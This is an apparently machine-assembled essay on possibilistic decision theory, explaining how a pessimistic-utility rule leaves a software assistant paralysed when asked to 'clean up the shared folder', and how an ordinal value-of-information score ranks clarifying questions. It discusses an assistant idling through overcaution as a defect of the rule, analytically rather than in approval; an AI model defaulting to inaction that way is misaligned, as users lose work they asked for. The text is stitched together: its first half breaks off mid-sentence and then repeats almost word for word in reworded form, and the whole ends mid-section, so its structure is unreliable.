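# Asking for clarification when worst-case caution about human preferences stops an agent from acting

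## How worst-case caution about preferences stops an agent from acting

An agent faces preference uncertainty when it acts for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants, as secretaries, trustees and software assistants all do to some degree. The standard approach in decision theory is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to each set of wishes the person might have, scores each action under each set, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. A more cautious agent judges each action by its lowest score under any plausible set of wishes. This guards against gross mistakes, but it can also paralyze the agent. Often every action is bad under some plausible set of wishes, so none scores better than inaction and the agent does nothing. Asking the person what they want is the obvious remedy, but how much it can help depends on what caused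 the paralysis.

### Plausibility without probabilities

The agent starts with a set of preference hypotheses, each a complete guess at what the person wants that specifies how good every available action would be. A possibility distribution ranks the hypotheses by plausibility, giving each hypothesis h a degree π(h) between 0 and 1. A degree of 0 means that the agent has ruled h out, and 1 means that it has no reason to doubt h. The degrees need not sum to 1. Several hypotheses can have degree 1, and usually the only requirement is that at least one does. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, describe the two extremes: under complete knowledge, one candidate has degree 1 and all the others 0, while under total ignorance, every candidate has degree 1.

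This ranking gives each claim a possibility and a necessity. The possibility of a claim is the degree of the most plausible hypothesis under which it is true. Its necessity, which measures how certain it is, is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. If the most plausible hypothesis under which a user does not want her drafts kept has degree 0.4, then "she wants them kept" has necessity 0.6. A claim about which nothing is known has possibility 1 and necessity 0.

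In 1995 two French computer scientists proposed a way of choosing actions on this basis: Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*. Their pessimistic utility, written for preference hypotheses, is

V(a) = min over all h of max(1 − π(h), u(a, h))

where u(a, h) is the worth of action a if hypothesis h is true, from 0 (as bad as it gets) to 1 (fully satisfactory). It reads best from the inside out. For a single hypothesis, 1 − π(h) works as a floor. A far-fetched hypothesis with possibility 0.2 has a floor of 0.8, so even a disaster under that hypothesis cannot pull the action's score below 0.8. A hypothesis with possibility 1 has a floor of 0, and whatever is bad about the action under it counts in full. The score of the action is the lowest value left after the agent has applied all the floors. When each action is simply acceptable or unacceptable,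 V(a) is exactly the necessity of "a is acceptable", and the general formula extends the same idea to satisfaction by degrees.

If every hypothesis is fully possible, all the floors are 0 and V(a) equals the smallest u(a, h). Choosing the action with the highest V(a) then follows the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) therefore calls pessimistic utility a weighted extension of Wald's criterion.

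The optimistic counterpart scores an action a by the maximum over h of min(π(h), u(a, h)), so an action scores well if at least one plausible hypothesis makes it good. An agent that used this rule on someone else's behalf would risk that person's property whenever a single plausible hypothesis favored doing so.

Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, gives two practical reasons to prefer the pessimistic rule to an average: probability does not suit every kind of uncertainty, and even where it does, probabilities and utilities can be hard to assess. An assistant with a new user may be able to judge that "keep the drafts" is at least as plausible as "delete them", but it has no record from which to estimate a probability of 55 per cent. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, describe the framework as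 suited to one-shot decisions, whereas someone who maximises expected utility averages over outcomes as if the same problem came up repeatedly. A good average over many decisions does not help a user who has lost the only copy of a manuscript.

The rule can also be derived from axioms, in two styles. The first follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from conditions on how a person ranks gambles. Giang and Shenoy (2013) explain in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* that a person's ranking of possibilistic gambles fits the pessimistic formula exactly when it meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent. Equally good gambles must be interchangeable inside a larger gamble. Every gamble must be as good as some gamble in which the best prize is fully possible and the worst prize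 is possible to some degree. The fourth condition, uncertainty aversion, makes the formula pessimistic. If one gamble leaves every outcome at least as possible as a second gamble does, the first cannot be better than the second, so knowing less about the outcome never makes a gamble better.

The second style follows Leonard Savage, who started from a person's ranking of acts and derived both their beliefs and their utilities from it. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin did the same for the pessimistic and optimistic rules in *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (2001), using only bounded, ranked scales. The axioms make the rule coherent, but they do not show that an assistant should have this attitude towards other people's wishes.

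### The shared folder

A user tells a software assistant to "clean up the shared folder" and gives no further detail. The assistant considers three hypotheses about her preferences: she wants the old drafts deleted (D), she wants them kept in the archive (K), or she wants no file touched (N), perhaps because she meant only the folder's messy permissions. The assistant has no evidence against any of them, so all three have possibility 1 on a six-level scale: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

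| Action | Worth under D | Worth under K | Worth under N | Pessimistic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive the drafts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Leaving the folder alone is the default if the assistant neither acts nor asks. It irritates a user who wanted tidying, so it scores 0.2 in that case, but it never falls to the bottom of the scale. Deleting and archiving both can, so the assistant leaves the folder alone.

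Doing nothing may look sensible while N is a live hypothesis, and even a crude average with equal weights would favour it (about 0.47 against 0.33, ignoring that these levels are only ranked and do not strictly allow addition). Now suppose the assistant learns for certain that she does want the drafts dealt with, so N drops to possibility 0. Deleting still scores 0 because of K, archiving still scores 0 because of D, and leaving the folder alone still scores 0.2. The cautious assistant therefore still does nothing, even though it knows she does not want inaction and the crude average now favours either way of tidying, 0.5 against 0.2.

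The general condition falls straight out of the formula. Write v for the score of the default. An action a fails to beat the default exactly when there is some hypothesis h with

u(a, h) ≤ v and π(h) ≥ 1 − v

A hypothesis h blocks an action when the action does no better under h than the default's score and h is plausible enough that its floor doesn't raise the action above that score. The agent is paralyzed when every action other than the default has at least one blocking hypothesis, which can differ between actions. In the folder example, K blocks deletion and D blocks archiving, so removing N changed nothing.

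Each new hypothesis the agent thinks of can lower an action's score but never raise it, so an agent that imagines more ways to offend will get stuck more often. Duplicate hypotheses do no harm. If the assistant splits K into "archive by date" and "archive by author", and each available action is equally good under both, the scores don't change. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, point to this property in maximin and several related rules, and mention the suggestion that it is characteristic of complete ignorance. It is an advantage over equal-weight averaging, where the chosen action can depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. The disadvantage is that the number of hypotheses favouring an action doesn't count, so ninety-nine in favour cannot outweigh one against.

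The plausibility of a hypothesis, however, does affect the decision. With the default at 0.2, a hypothesis needs possibility 0.8 or more to block an action. If K and N both fell to 0.6 while D stayed at 1, deletion would score 0.4, the default would still score 0.2, and the assistant would delete. It would need some evidence against K and N, for example from an answer, but not certainty about D.

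### One scale for doubt and for satisfaction

That last calculation compared a floor of 0.4, which measures how implausible K is, with a worth of 0.2, which reflects how annoyed the user would be by an untidy folder. The comparison makes sense only if plausibility and satisfaction share one scale. This assumption is called commensurability in the literature, and it is easy to overlook because the rule seems to require so little else.

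Fargier and Perny give a small example of what can go wrong. One act yields the best of four outcomes in the more plausible of two states and the worst in the less plausible one. A second act yields the second-best and third-best outcomes in those states, respectively. The more plausible state has possibility 1 and the other 0.5. Coding the four outcomes as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 makes the first act score higher, 0.4 to 0.3. Coding them as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 makes the second score higher, 0.7 to 0.6. Both versions rank the outcomes and the states in the same order, but the outcome values have moved relative to the possibility values.

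The same thing happens in the folder example. If K and N stay at possibility 0.6 and "mildly irritated by an untidy folder" is recoded from 0.2 to 0.6, the order of the outcomes stays the same, because the value is still between 0 and 1. But the default now scores 0.6, deletion still scores 0.4, and the assistant is paralysed again. Anyone who builds such an agent from ranked judgements therefore also needs to know what level of implausibility is equivalent to a given level of annoyance. Fargier and Perny say that this has to come from questioning the decision maker. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest getting both kinds of level together, by having experts compare gambles. Both are demanding for an assistant that does not know what its user wants. The problem does not arise in the original folder example, where all three hypotheses have possibility 1, because all the floors are 0 and only the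 order of the outcomes matters.

### Three ways of being stuck

In the folder example as first described, an agent that reasons from the worst case clearly prefers the safe but useless default of doing nothing. The oldest complaint against worst-case reasoning is that it favours such options. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this with a table of a hundred states, where one action yields 1 in every state and the other yields 1,000 in ninety-nine states and 0 in the last. Maximin selects the first action, which looks absurd.

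They grant that maximin may make little sense if the numbers are dollars. But they reply that utilities mean nothing apart from a decision rule, and that the choice stops being strange once the numbers are read as the utilities of an agent that follows maximin. This reply works when an observer has inferred the utilities from the agent's own choices. It helps much less when the utilities are supposed to describe what *another person* would think of the result, because her annoyance at an untidy folder doesn't depend on which rule her assistant follows.

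Worst-case caution can also leave every action tied. Suppose this user would find an untouched folder as bad as a wrongly emptied one, so that leaving it alone is worth 0 under both D and K. All three actions now score 0, so the rule no longer favors inaction, and what the agent does depends on how the designer breaks ties. If ties go to the default, the agent does nothing. If they go to the first action on a list, the agent may delete everything, even though someone chose the rule for its caution. A designer who has only seen the agent sit idle might not notice which tie-breaking method it uses.

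The default can also be harmful. Suppose the disk is nearly full and tonight's backup will fail unless somebody frees some space. Leaving the folder alone is now worth only 0.2 under all three hypotheses. Deleting and archiving each still score 0 under at least one hypothesis, so the worst-case scores are 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as at the start, and the assistant does nothing even though it can foresee the loss. Its behavior looks the same as in the harmless case, but here waiting does harm whichever hypothesis is true, so an agent that treats inaction as neutral has misread its situation.

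None of these versions of the folder example includes a hedge, an action that is tolerable under every plausible hypothesis. If the assistant could copy the drafts to an external drive before removing them, and that were worth 0.4 under each of D, K and N, it would do so at once. Pessimistic utility does not favour inaction as such. It stops an agent from acting only when the hypotheses conflict and no hedge is available. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day, where staying dry matters more than having nothing to carry. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0, because rain is fully plausible and getting wet violates the main goal. Taking it violates only the minor goal, whatever the weather, so the cautious person takes it.

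### The drowning effect

The ties in these examples come from a defect called the drowning effect. An action's score depends only on its lowest value, so its other values have no effect. For example, a fourth action, wiping the whole folder, including the finished reports, is worth 0 under D, K and N, so it scores 0. Deleting the drafts also scores 0, even though it is exactly right under one of the three hypotheses. If leaving the folder alone were not an option, the assistant would have no reason to prefer archiving the drafts to wiping the whole folder.

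Unlikely bad outcomes can also drown, meaning that they don't affect a plan's score. Ben Amor and colleagues give the example of a startup owner who chooses at each of two steps between saving money and advertising. One plan leads to an outcome of at least 0.5 along every path. Another has a path with possibility 0.2 that ends at 0.3. Both plans score 0.5 because the bad path's floor of 0.8 replaces its outcome of 0.3. Ben Amor and colleagues point out that the rule can therefore violate Pareto efficiency, the principle that a plan should rank higher than another if it is never worse and sometimes better.

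Dubois and colleagues prove that, under a family of rules that includes pessimistic utility, an act that is at least as good as another in every state never receives a lower score, though it may not receive a higher one. They also show that this family does not in general satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that the parts two acts have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. For example, suppose two actions differ only under D, where one is worth 1 and the other 0.4. If both are worth 1 under K and N, their pessimistic scores are 1 and 0.4. If both are worth 0.2 under K and N, both score 0.2, so the difference under D no longer affects the choice.

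Giang and Shenoy object to the whole approach on this basis. They call it unreasonable that the pessimistic rule is indifferent between the worst prize for certain and a gamble in which the best and worst prizes are both fully possible. The optimistic rule errs the other way, treating the best prize for certain as equal to a gamble that may end in the worst. They say each rule treats roughly half of all gambles as equivalent. They blame the axioms, which require even the certain worst prize to be as good as some gamble in which the best prize is fully possible. They also doubt that pessimism belongs in the theory at all. In ordinary expected utility theory, cautious and bold people have different utility functions, but the same theory covers both.

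The argument about indifference seems to me the stronger one for present purposes—

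## How worst-case caution about preferences stops an agent from acting

An agent faces preference uncertainty when it acts for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Secretaries, trustees and software assistants all face it to some degree. The standard approach in decision theory is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to each set of wishes the person might have, scores each action under each set, and takes the action with the best average. A more cautious agent judges each action by its worst case across the wishes the person might plausibly have. This guards against gross mistakes, but often every action is bad under some plausible set of wishes. No action then scores better than inaction, and the agent is paralyzed. Asking the person is the obvious remedy, but how much a question helps depends on how the agent got stuck.

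### Plausibility without probabilities

The agent starts with a set of preference hypotheses. Each is a guess at what the person wants, detailed enough to determine how good every available action would be. A possibility distribution ranks the hypotheses by plausibility, giving each hypothesis h a degree π(h) between 0 and 1, where 0 means the agent has ruled h out and 1 means it has no evidence against h. The degrees need not sum to 1, and several hypotheses can have degree 1. Usually the only requirement is that at least one does. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, describe the two extremes as complete knowledge, where one candidate has degree 1 and all the others 0, and total ignorance, where every candidate has degree 1.

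This ranking gives two measures. The possibility of a claim is the degree of the most plausible hypothesis under which the claim is true. Its necessity, which expresses how certain the claim is, is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. If the most plausible hypothesis under which a user does not want her drafts kept has degree 0.4, then "she wants them kept" has necessity 0.6. When the agent has no idea whether a claim is true, the claim has possibility 1 and necessity 0.

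Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a way of choosing actions on this basis. For preference hypotheses, their pessimistic utility is

V(a) = min over all h of max(1 − π(h), u(a, h))

where u(a, h) is the worth of action a if hypothesis h is true, from 0 (as bad as it gets) to 1 (fully satisfactory). It reads best from the inside out. For a single hypothesis, 1 − π(h) works as a floor. A far-fetched hypothesis with possibility 0.2 has a floor of 0.8, so even a disaster under that hypothesis cannot pull the action's score below 0.8. A hypothesis with possibility 1 has a floor of 0, and whatever is bad about the action under it counts in full. The score of the action is the lowest value left after the agent has applied all the floors. When each action is simply acceptable or unacceptable, V(a) is exactly the necessity of "a is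 acceptable", and the general formula extends the same idea to satisfaction by degrees.

If every hypothesis is fully possible, all the floors are 0 and V(a) equals the smallest u(a, h). Choosing the action with the highest V(a) then follows the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (2013) call pessimistic utility a weighted extension of Wald's criterion.

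The optimistic counterpart takes the maximum over h of min(π(h), u(a, h)), so an action scores well if it is good under at least one plausible hypothesis. An agent that used this rule on someone else's behalf would be risking that person's property on the basis of a single favorable guess.

Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, gives two practical reasons to prefer the pessimistic rule to an average. Probability may not suit every kind of uncertainty, and even where it does, probabilities and utilities can be hard to assess. For example, an assistant with a new user may be able to judge that "keep the drafts" is at least as plausible as "delete them", but it has no record from which to put the probability at 55 per cent. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, add that the framework suits one-shot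 decisions. Maximising expected utility averages over outcomes as if the same problem kept recurring, which doesn't help a user who has lost the only copy of a manuscript.

The rule can also be derived from axioms in two ways. One follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from conditions on how a person ranks gambles. In the possibilistic version, a gamble is a list of outcomes, each with a degree of possibility. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, state that a person's ranking of such gambles fits the pessimistic formula exactly when it meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Equally good gambles must be interchangeable inside a larger gamble. Every gamble must be as good as some gamble in which the best prize is fully possible and the worst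 prize is possible to some degree. The last condition, uncertainty aversion, makes the ranking pessimistic by requiring that a gamble never be better than another if it leaves every outcome at least as possible and is therefore no more informative.

The other style follows Leonard Savage, who started from a person's ranking of acts and derived both beliefs and utilities from it. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin did the same for the pessimistic and optimistic rules in *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (2001), using only bounded, ranked scales. The axioms make the rule coherent, but they do not show that an assistant should have this attitude towards other people's wishes.

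### The shared folder

A user tells a software assistant to "clean up the shared folder." The assistant considers three hypotheses about her preferences. She may want the old drafts deleted (D), she may want them moved to the archive (K), or she may want no files touched (N), perhaps because she meant only the folder's messy permissions. The assistant has no evidence against any of these, so all three have possibility 1 on a scale of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

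| Action | Worth under D | Worth under K | Worth under N | Pessimistic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive the drafts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

By default, if the assistant neither acts nor asks, it leaves the folder alone. This irritates a user who wanted tidying, so it scores 0.2 for that user, but it never reaches the bottom of the scale. Deleting and archiving both can, so the assistant leaves the folder alone.

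Inaction may look sensible while N is still a live hypothesis. Even a crude average with equal weights would favour it, at about 0.47 against 0.33, if one ignores that the scale is ordinal and its levels can be ranked but not added. Now suppose the assistant learns for certain that she wants the drafts dealt with, so that N drops to possibility 0. Deleting still scores 0 because of K, archiving still scores 0 because of D, and leaving the folder alone still scores 0.2. The crude average would now favour either way of tidying, at 0.5 against 0.2, but the cautious assistant still does nothing, even though it knows that she doesn't want inaction.

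The general condition falls straight out of the formula. Write v for the score of the default. An action a fails to beat the default exactly when there is some hypothesis h with

u(a, h) ≤ v and π(h) ≥ 1 − v

A hypothesis h blocks an action when the action's score under h is no higher than the default's score and h is plausible enough that its floor doesn't raise the action's score above the default's. The agent is paralyzed when every action other than the default has at least one blocking hypothesis, which can differ between actions. In the folder example, K blocks deletion and D blocks archiving, so removing N changed nothing.

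Each new hypothesis the agent thinks of can lower an action's score but never raise it, so an agent that thinks of more ways to offend will tend to get stuck more often. Duplicate hypotheses do no harm. If the assistant splits K into "archive by date" and "archive by author", and every available action is equally good under both, all the scores stay the same. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, point to this property in maximin and several related rules, and mention the suggestion that it is characteristic of complete ignorance. It is an advantage over equal-weight averaging, where the result can depend on how finely someone happened to divide the hypotheses. However, the number of hypotheses on each side never counts, so ninety-nine in favour of an action cannot outweigh one against it.

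Whether a hypothesis can block an action depends on how plausible it is. When the default scores 0.2, a hypothesis needs a possibility of at least 0.8 to block anything. If K and N both fell to 0.6 while D stayed at 1, deletion would score 0.4 and the default would still score 0.2, so the assistant would delete. The assistant would need some evidence against K and N, for example from an answer, but would not have to be certain of D.

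### One scale for doubt and for satisfaction

The last calculation compared a floor of 0.4, which reflects how implausible K is, with a worth of 0.2, which reflects how annoyed the user would be by an untidy folder. This comparison makes sense only if plausibility and satisfaction share one scale, an assumption decision theorists call commensurability. It is easy to overlook because the rule needs little else.

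Fargier and Perny give an example of what can go wrong. One act yields the best of four outcomes in the more plausible state, which has possibility 1, and the worst in the less plausible state, which has possibility 0.5. Another act yields the second-best and third-best outcomes, respectively. The act with the extreme outcomes wins by 0.4 to 0.3 if the four outcomes are coded as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the act with the middling outcomes wins by 0.7 to 0.6 if they are coded as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Both codings rank the outcomes in the same order and the states in the same order, and differ only in where the outcomes fall relative to the states.

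The same thing happens in the folder example. If K and N stay at possibility 0.6 and "mildly irritated by an untidy folder" is recoded from 0.2 to 0.6, the order of the outcomes does not change, since the value still lies between 0 and 1. But the default now scores 0.6 while deletion still scores 0.4, so the assistant is paralysed again. Anyone who builds such an agent from ranked judgements therefore also needs to judge which levels of implausibility match which levels of annoyance. Fargier and Perny say that this judgement has to come from questioning the decision maker. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest getting both kinds of level together by having experts compare gambles. Both are hard to do for an assistant whose trouble is that it does not know its user's mind. The problem does not arise when all three hypotheses have possibility 1, as in the table, because all the floors are then 0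 and only the order of the outcomes matters.

### Three ways of being stuck

In the table, the agent strictly prefers doing nothing, a safe but useless default. This is a familiar complaint against worst-case reasoning, and Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate it with an example that has a hundred states. One action yields 1 in every state, and the other yields 1,000 in ninety-nine states and 0 in the last. Maximin chooses the action that always yields 1, which looks absurd.

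They reply that maximin may make little sense if the numbers are dollars, but that utilities mean nothing apart from a decision rule. On their view, the choice stops being strange once we read the numbers as the utilities of an agent that follows maximin. This works when an observer has inferred the utilities from the agent's own choices. It helps much less when the utilities have to describe what another person would think of the result, because her annoyance at an untidy folder doesn't depend on which rule her assistant follows.

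All the actions can also end up tied at the lowest score. Suppose this user would find an untouched folder as bad as a wrongly emptied one, so that leaving it alone is worth 0 under both D and K. All three actions then score 0, so the rule no longer favors inaction, and what the agent does depends on how the designer breaks ties. If ties go to the default, the agent does nothing. If they go to the first action on a list, it may delete the drafts, even though the rule was chosen for its caution. A designer who has only seen the agent sit idle might not notice how it breaks ties.

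The default action can itself be harmful. Suppose the disk is nearly full and tonight's backup will fail unless someone frees some space. Leaving the folder alone is now poor under all three hypotheses, including N, and is worth 0.2 under each. Deleting and archiving each still score 0 in their worst case. The worst-case scores are therefore 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as at the start, so the assistant does nothing even though it can foresee the loss. To an observer, this looks the same as the harmless case. But waiting now does harm whichever hypothesis is true, so an agent that treats inaction as neutral is mistaken.

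None of these versions of the folder offers a hedge, an action that is tolerable under every plausible hypothesis. If the assistant could copy the drafts to an external drive before removing them, and that were worth 0.4 under each of D, K and N, it would do so. Pessimistic utility does not favour inaction as such. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, work through the case of the umbrella on a cloudy day. Staying dry has top priority, and not having to carry things has a lower one. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0, because rain is fully plausible and getting wet violates the main goal. Taking it violates only the minor goal, whatever the weather, so the cautious person takes it.

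### The drowning effect

The ties in these examples come from a defect that researchers call the drowning effect. An action's score depends only on its lowest value. If the assistant could also wipe the whole folder, including the finished reports, that action would be worth 0 under D, K and N. It would therefore score 0, the same as deleting the drafts, even though deleting the drafts is exactly right under one of the three hypotheses. If leaving the folder alone were not an option, the assistant would have no reason to prefer archiving the drafts to wiping the whole folder.

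Unlikely bad outcomes can also drown, leaving a plan's score unchanged. In a worked example from Ben Amor and colleagues, a startup owner chooses at each of two steps between saving money and advertising. One plan guarantees an outcome of at least 0.5 along every path. Another has a path with possibility 0.2 that ends at 0.3. Both plans score 0.5, because the rule values a path with possibility 0.2 at no less than 0.8, so the 0.3 outcome has no effect. The rule can therefore violate Pareto efficiency, the principle that a plan should rank above another if it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere.

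Dubois and colleagues prove, for a family of rules that includes pessimistic utility, that an act at least as good as another in every state never receives a lower score, though it may not receive a higher one. They also show that this family does not in general satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the parts two acts have in common should not affect the choice between them. An invented example shows how the pessimistic rule violates this principle. Suppose two actions differ only under D, where one is worth 1 and the other 0.4. If both are worth 1 under K and N, their scores are 1 and 0.4. If both are worth 0.2 under K and N, both score 0.2, so the difference under D no longer affects the choice.

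Giang and Shenoy turn this into an objection to the whole approach. Under the pessimistic rule, getting the worst prize for certain ties with a gamble in which the best and worst prizes are both fully possible, which they call unreasonable. Under the optimistic rule, getting the best prize for certain ties with a gamble that may end in the worst. They say each rule treats roughly half of all gambles as equally good. They find fault with the axioms too, which make even the certain worst prize as good as some gamble in which the best prize is fully possible. They also doubt that pessimism belongs in the theory, since ordinary expected utility theory describes cautious and bold people with different utility functions rather than different theories.

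The complaint about ties is harder to answer, because treating a certain failure as equal to a possible one makes nobody safer. By contrast, one can defend giving an action no credit for a possible success when the possible failure is grave.

Giang and Shenoy's own rule, from 2001, scores each action by a pair of numbers, the possibility of the best outcome and the possibility of the worst. In the folder example, deleting and archiving both score (1, 1) because success and failure are both fully possible, while wiping the folder scores (0, 1) and correctly ranks below them. The score for the default, leaving the folder alone, depends on which pair represents mild irritation. If that pair is (1, 0.8), the default scores (1, 0.8) and wins again. If it is (0.2, 1), the default scores (1, 1) and ties with deleting and archiving. Weng finds that many gambles share scores in general, and that more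 share (1, 1) than any other score. By Weng's formulas, a scale of eleven levels and five outcomes allows 61,051 different gambles but only 21 scores.

A finer repair compares the worst values of two actions, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. Ben Amor and colleagues extend this idea to decisions in several steps and prove that it restores Pareto efficiency. It would help if the default were so harmful that it was worth 0 under every hypothesis. Deleting and archiving are each worth 1 under some hypothesis, so both would then beat inaction, though they would still tie with each other at 0, 0, 1. In the original folder example, the assistant would still do nothing, because the refinement only breaks ties, and inaction's worst value is 0.2 while the other actions' is 0. Less severe rules exist, such as minimax regret, which judges an action by how far it might fall short of the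 best one available, but the assistant can't learn from any decision rule whether D or K is true.

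## The value of a question without probabilities

The user's answer can settle whether she wants the old drafts deleted (D), archived (K) or left where they are (N), which no decision rule can do. But asking interrupts her, and some answers would leave the assistant still unable to act, so it needs a way to score a question before asking it. Decision theorists normally use the expected value of information, which requires probabilities. An agent that only ranks its hypotheses by plausibility needs an ordinal substitute. One exists and gives sensible results for many questions, but it can rate a useful question as worthless.

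### The usual formula and its missing inputs

For a question q with possible answers o, the expected value of information is

EVI(q) = [sum over all o of p(o) · max over a of E(u(a) | o)] − max over a of E(u(a))

Here p(o) is the probability of answer o, E(u(a)) is the expected worth of action a now, and E(u(a) | o) is its expected worth after the agent hears o. The agent finds the best action for each answer, averages the expected worths of these actions weighted by p(o), and subtracts the expected worth of the best action without asking. It also subtracts any loss from asking.

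Suppose that D, K and N each have probability one third, and that the levels in the folder example are real quantities. Without asking, the best action is to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0.47 on average. Asking "Which of the three do you want?" always leads to an action worth 1, so that question is worth 0.53. The answer to "May I delete the drafts?" is "yes" one time in three, and deletion is then worth 1. After a "no", K and N are equally likely, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0.6 on average. The overall average is 0.73, so this question is worth 0.27. If an interruption reduces the value by 0.1, both questions are still worth asking.

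The assistant has almost none of these inputs. It has no probabilities for the answers or for the hypotheses that remain after each answer. Its levels of satisfaction are only ranked, so it can't average them or subtract a penalty for interrupting.

Assuming equal probabilities only appears to solve the problem of not knowing them. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (Drougard, Farges and colleagues, 2013) discusses a robot that has to find the exit of an unfamiliar room. The exit is almost certainly in a wall, but it could be a staircase in the middle of the floor. The robot has to give the staircase some small probability, because otherwise no observation could convince it that the staircase is there. Its experience doesn't determine what that probability should be, yet the choice can change what the robot does. An assistant has the same difficulty assigning a probability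 to the possibility that "clean up the shared folder" referred only to the permissions.

### How an answer changes the possibilities

In *A possibilistic model for qualitative sequential decision problems under uncertainty in partially observable environments*, Sabbadin (1999) provides the components of an ordinal version. He starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and learns about the hidden state of the world from observations. He replaces the probabilities with degrees of possibility and the expected utility with pessimistic utility. We can apply this model to questions by treating the user's preferences as the hidden state and her answers as the observations. A question is then an action that produces an observation without changing the folder.

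When an answer o arrives, the agent updates its possibility distribution in two steps. For each hypothesis h it takes the smaller of two degrees, the possibility of h before the answer and the possibility that the user would give this answer if h were true:

π(h, o) = min(π(h), π(o | h))

The highest value of π(h, o) across the hypotheses is Π(o), the possibility of the answer. Any hypothesis whose π(h, o) equals Π(o) then gets a possibility of 1, and every other hypothesis keeps its π(h, o).

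Until a later section, I will assume that the user answers truthfully. The possibility of every hypothesis that contradicts the answer then drops to 0. The most plausible remaining hypothesis rises to 1 if it was not already there, and the others keep their values. Suppose D has possibility 1, K has 0.6 and N has 0.4, and the user answers "no" to "May I delete the drafts?" D drops to 0, K rises to 1 and N remains at 0.4.

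Bayes' rule, the probabilistic equivalent, would keep the ratio between K and N. Sabbadin explains that possibility theory also has a version based on multiplication, which here would raise N to about 0.67. He uses the minimum because multiplication has no meaning on a scale of ranked levels. With the minimum, several new distributions can fit the same answer, so Sabbadin adopts the usual convention of choosing the least specific one, which gives each hypothesis the highest degree that fits.

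Anyone implementing this rule should take it from his general definition, because a later formula in the paper, as printed, leaves a hypothesis's earlier degree out of the comparison that decides which hypotheses move up to 1. With that formula, an implausible hypothesis can rise to 1 merely because it is compatible with the answer. Drougard and colleagues give the rule in the same form as here.

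### Scoring a question by its worst plausible answer

Write V*(o) for the best pessimistic utility available after answer o, once the agent has updated its hypotheses. The score of a question is then

W(q) = min over all o of max(1 − Π(o), V*(o))

This has the same form as the pessimistic utility of an action, with answers in place of hypotheses. Sabbadin compares the procedure to a game in which Nature picks the worst possible observation after each of the agent's moves.

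The agent should ask if W(q) is higher than the best score it can get by acting now. In this comparison the question is free. For a question with a cost, the assistant can use an idea from Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang (1998), in *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making*. They suggest that when intermediate actions affect satisfaction, the most natural purely qualitative method is to take the minimum of the action's own satisfaction degree and the value of what follows. An interruption therefore acts as a ceiling. If the user can be satisfied to degree 0.8 at most once the assistant has disturbed her, then

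W(q) = min(0.8, min over all o of max(1 − Π(o), V*(o)))

Unlike a fixed deduction, a ceiling lowers only the results above it. A perfect result drops from 1 to 0.8, but a result worth 0.6 is unchanged. A second interruption with the same ceiling lowers nothing further, which causes trouble when the agent has to decide when to stop asking. The ceiling must be on the same scale as the other levels, so somebody has to judge how bad an interruption is compared with an untidy folder. If this user hated being interrupted as much as she hated the mess, the ceiling would be 0.2 and no question could be better than leaving the folder alone.

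The formula also shows when a question fails. Let v be the best score available now, and suppose that the ceiling is higher than v. A question fails to beat v exactly when it has some answer o with

V*(o) ≤ v and Π(o) ≥ 1 − v

In words, one sufficiently plausible answer after which the agent is still stuck cancels the benefit of all the others.

### Four questions about the folder

In the original folder example, D, K and N all have possibility 1, and the best score now is 0.2. Every answer in the table below is fully plausible, so all the floors are 0.

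| Question | Worst answer | Best action after that answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three do you want? | Any of them | The one she names, worth 1 | 0.8 |
| May I delete the drafts? | No | Leave the folder alone, worth 0.2 | 0.2 |
| May I archive the drafts? | No | Leave the folder alone, worth 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Should I change anything at all? | Yes | Leave the folder alone, worth 0.2 | 0.2 |

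The open question works because every answer identifies the right action. Its score is 0.8 rather than 1 only because of the ceiling. That is still clearly higher than 0.2, so the assistant asks.

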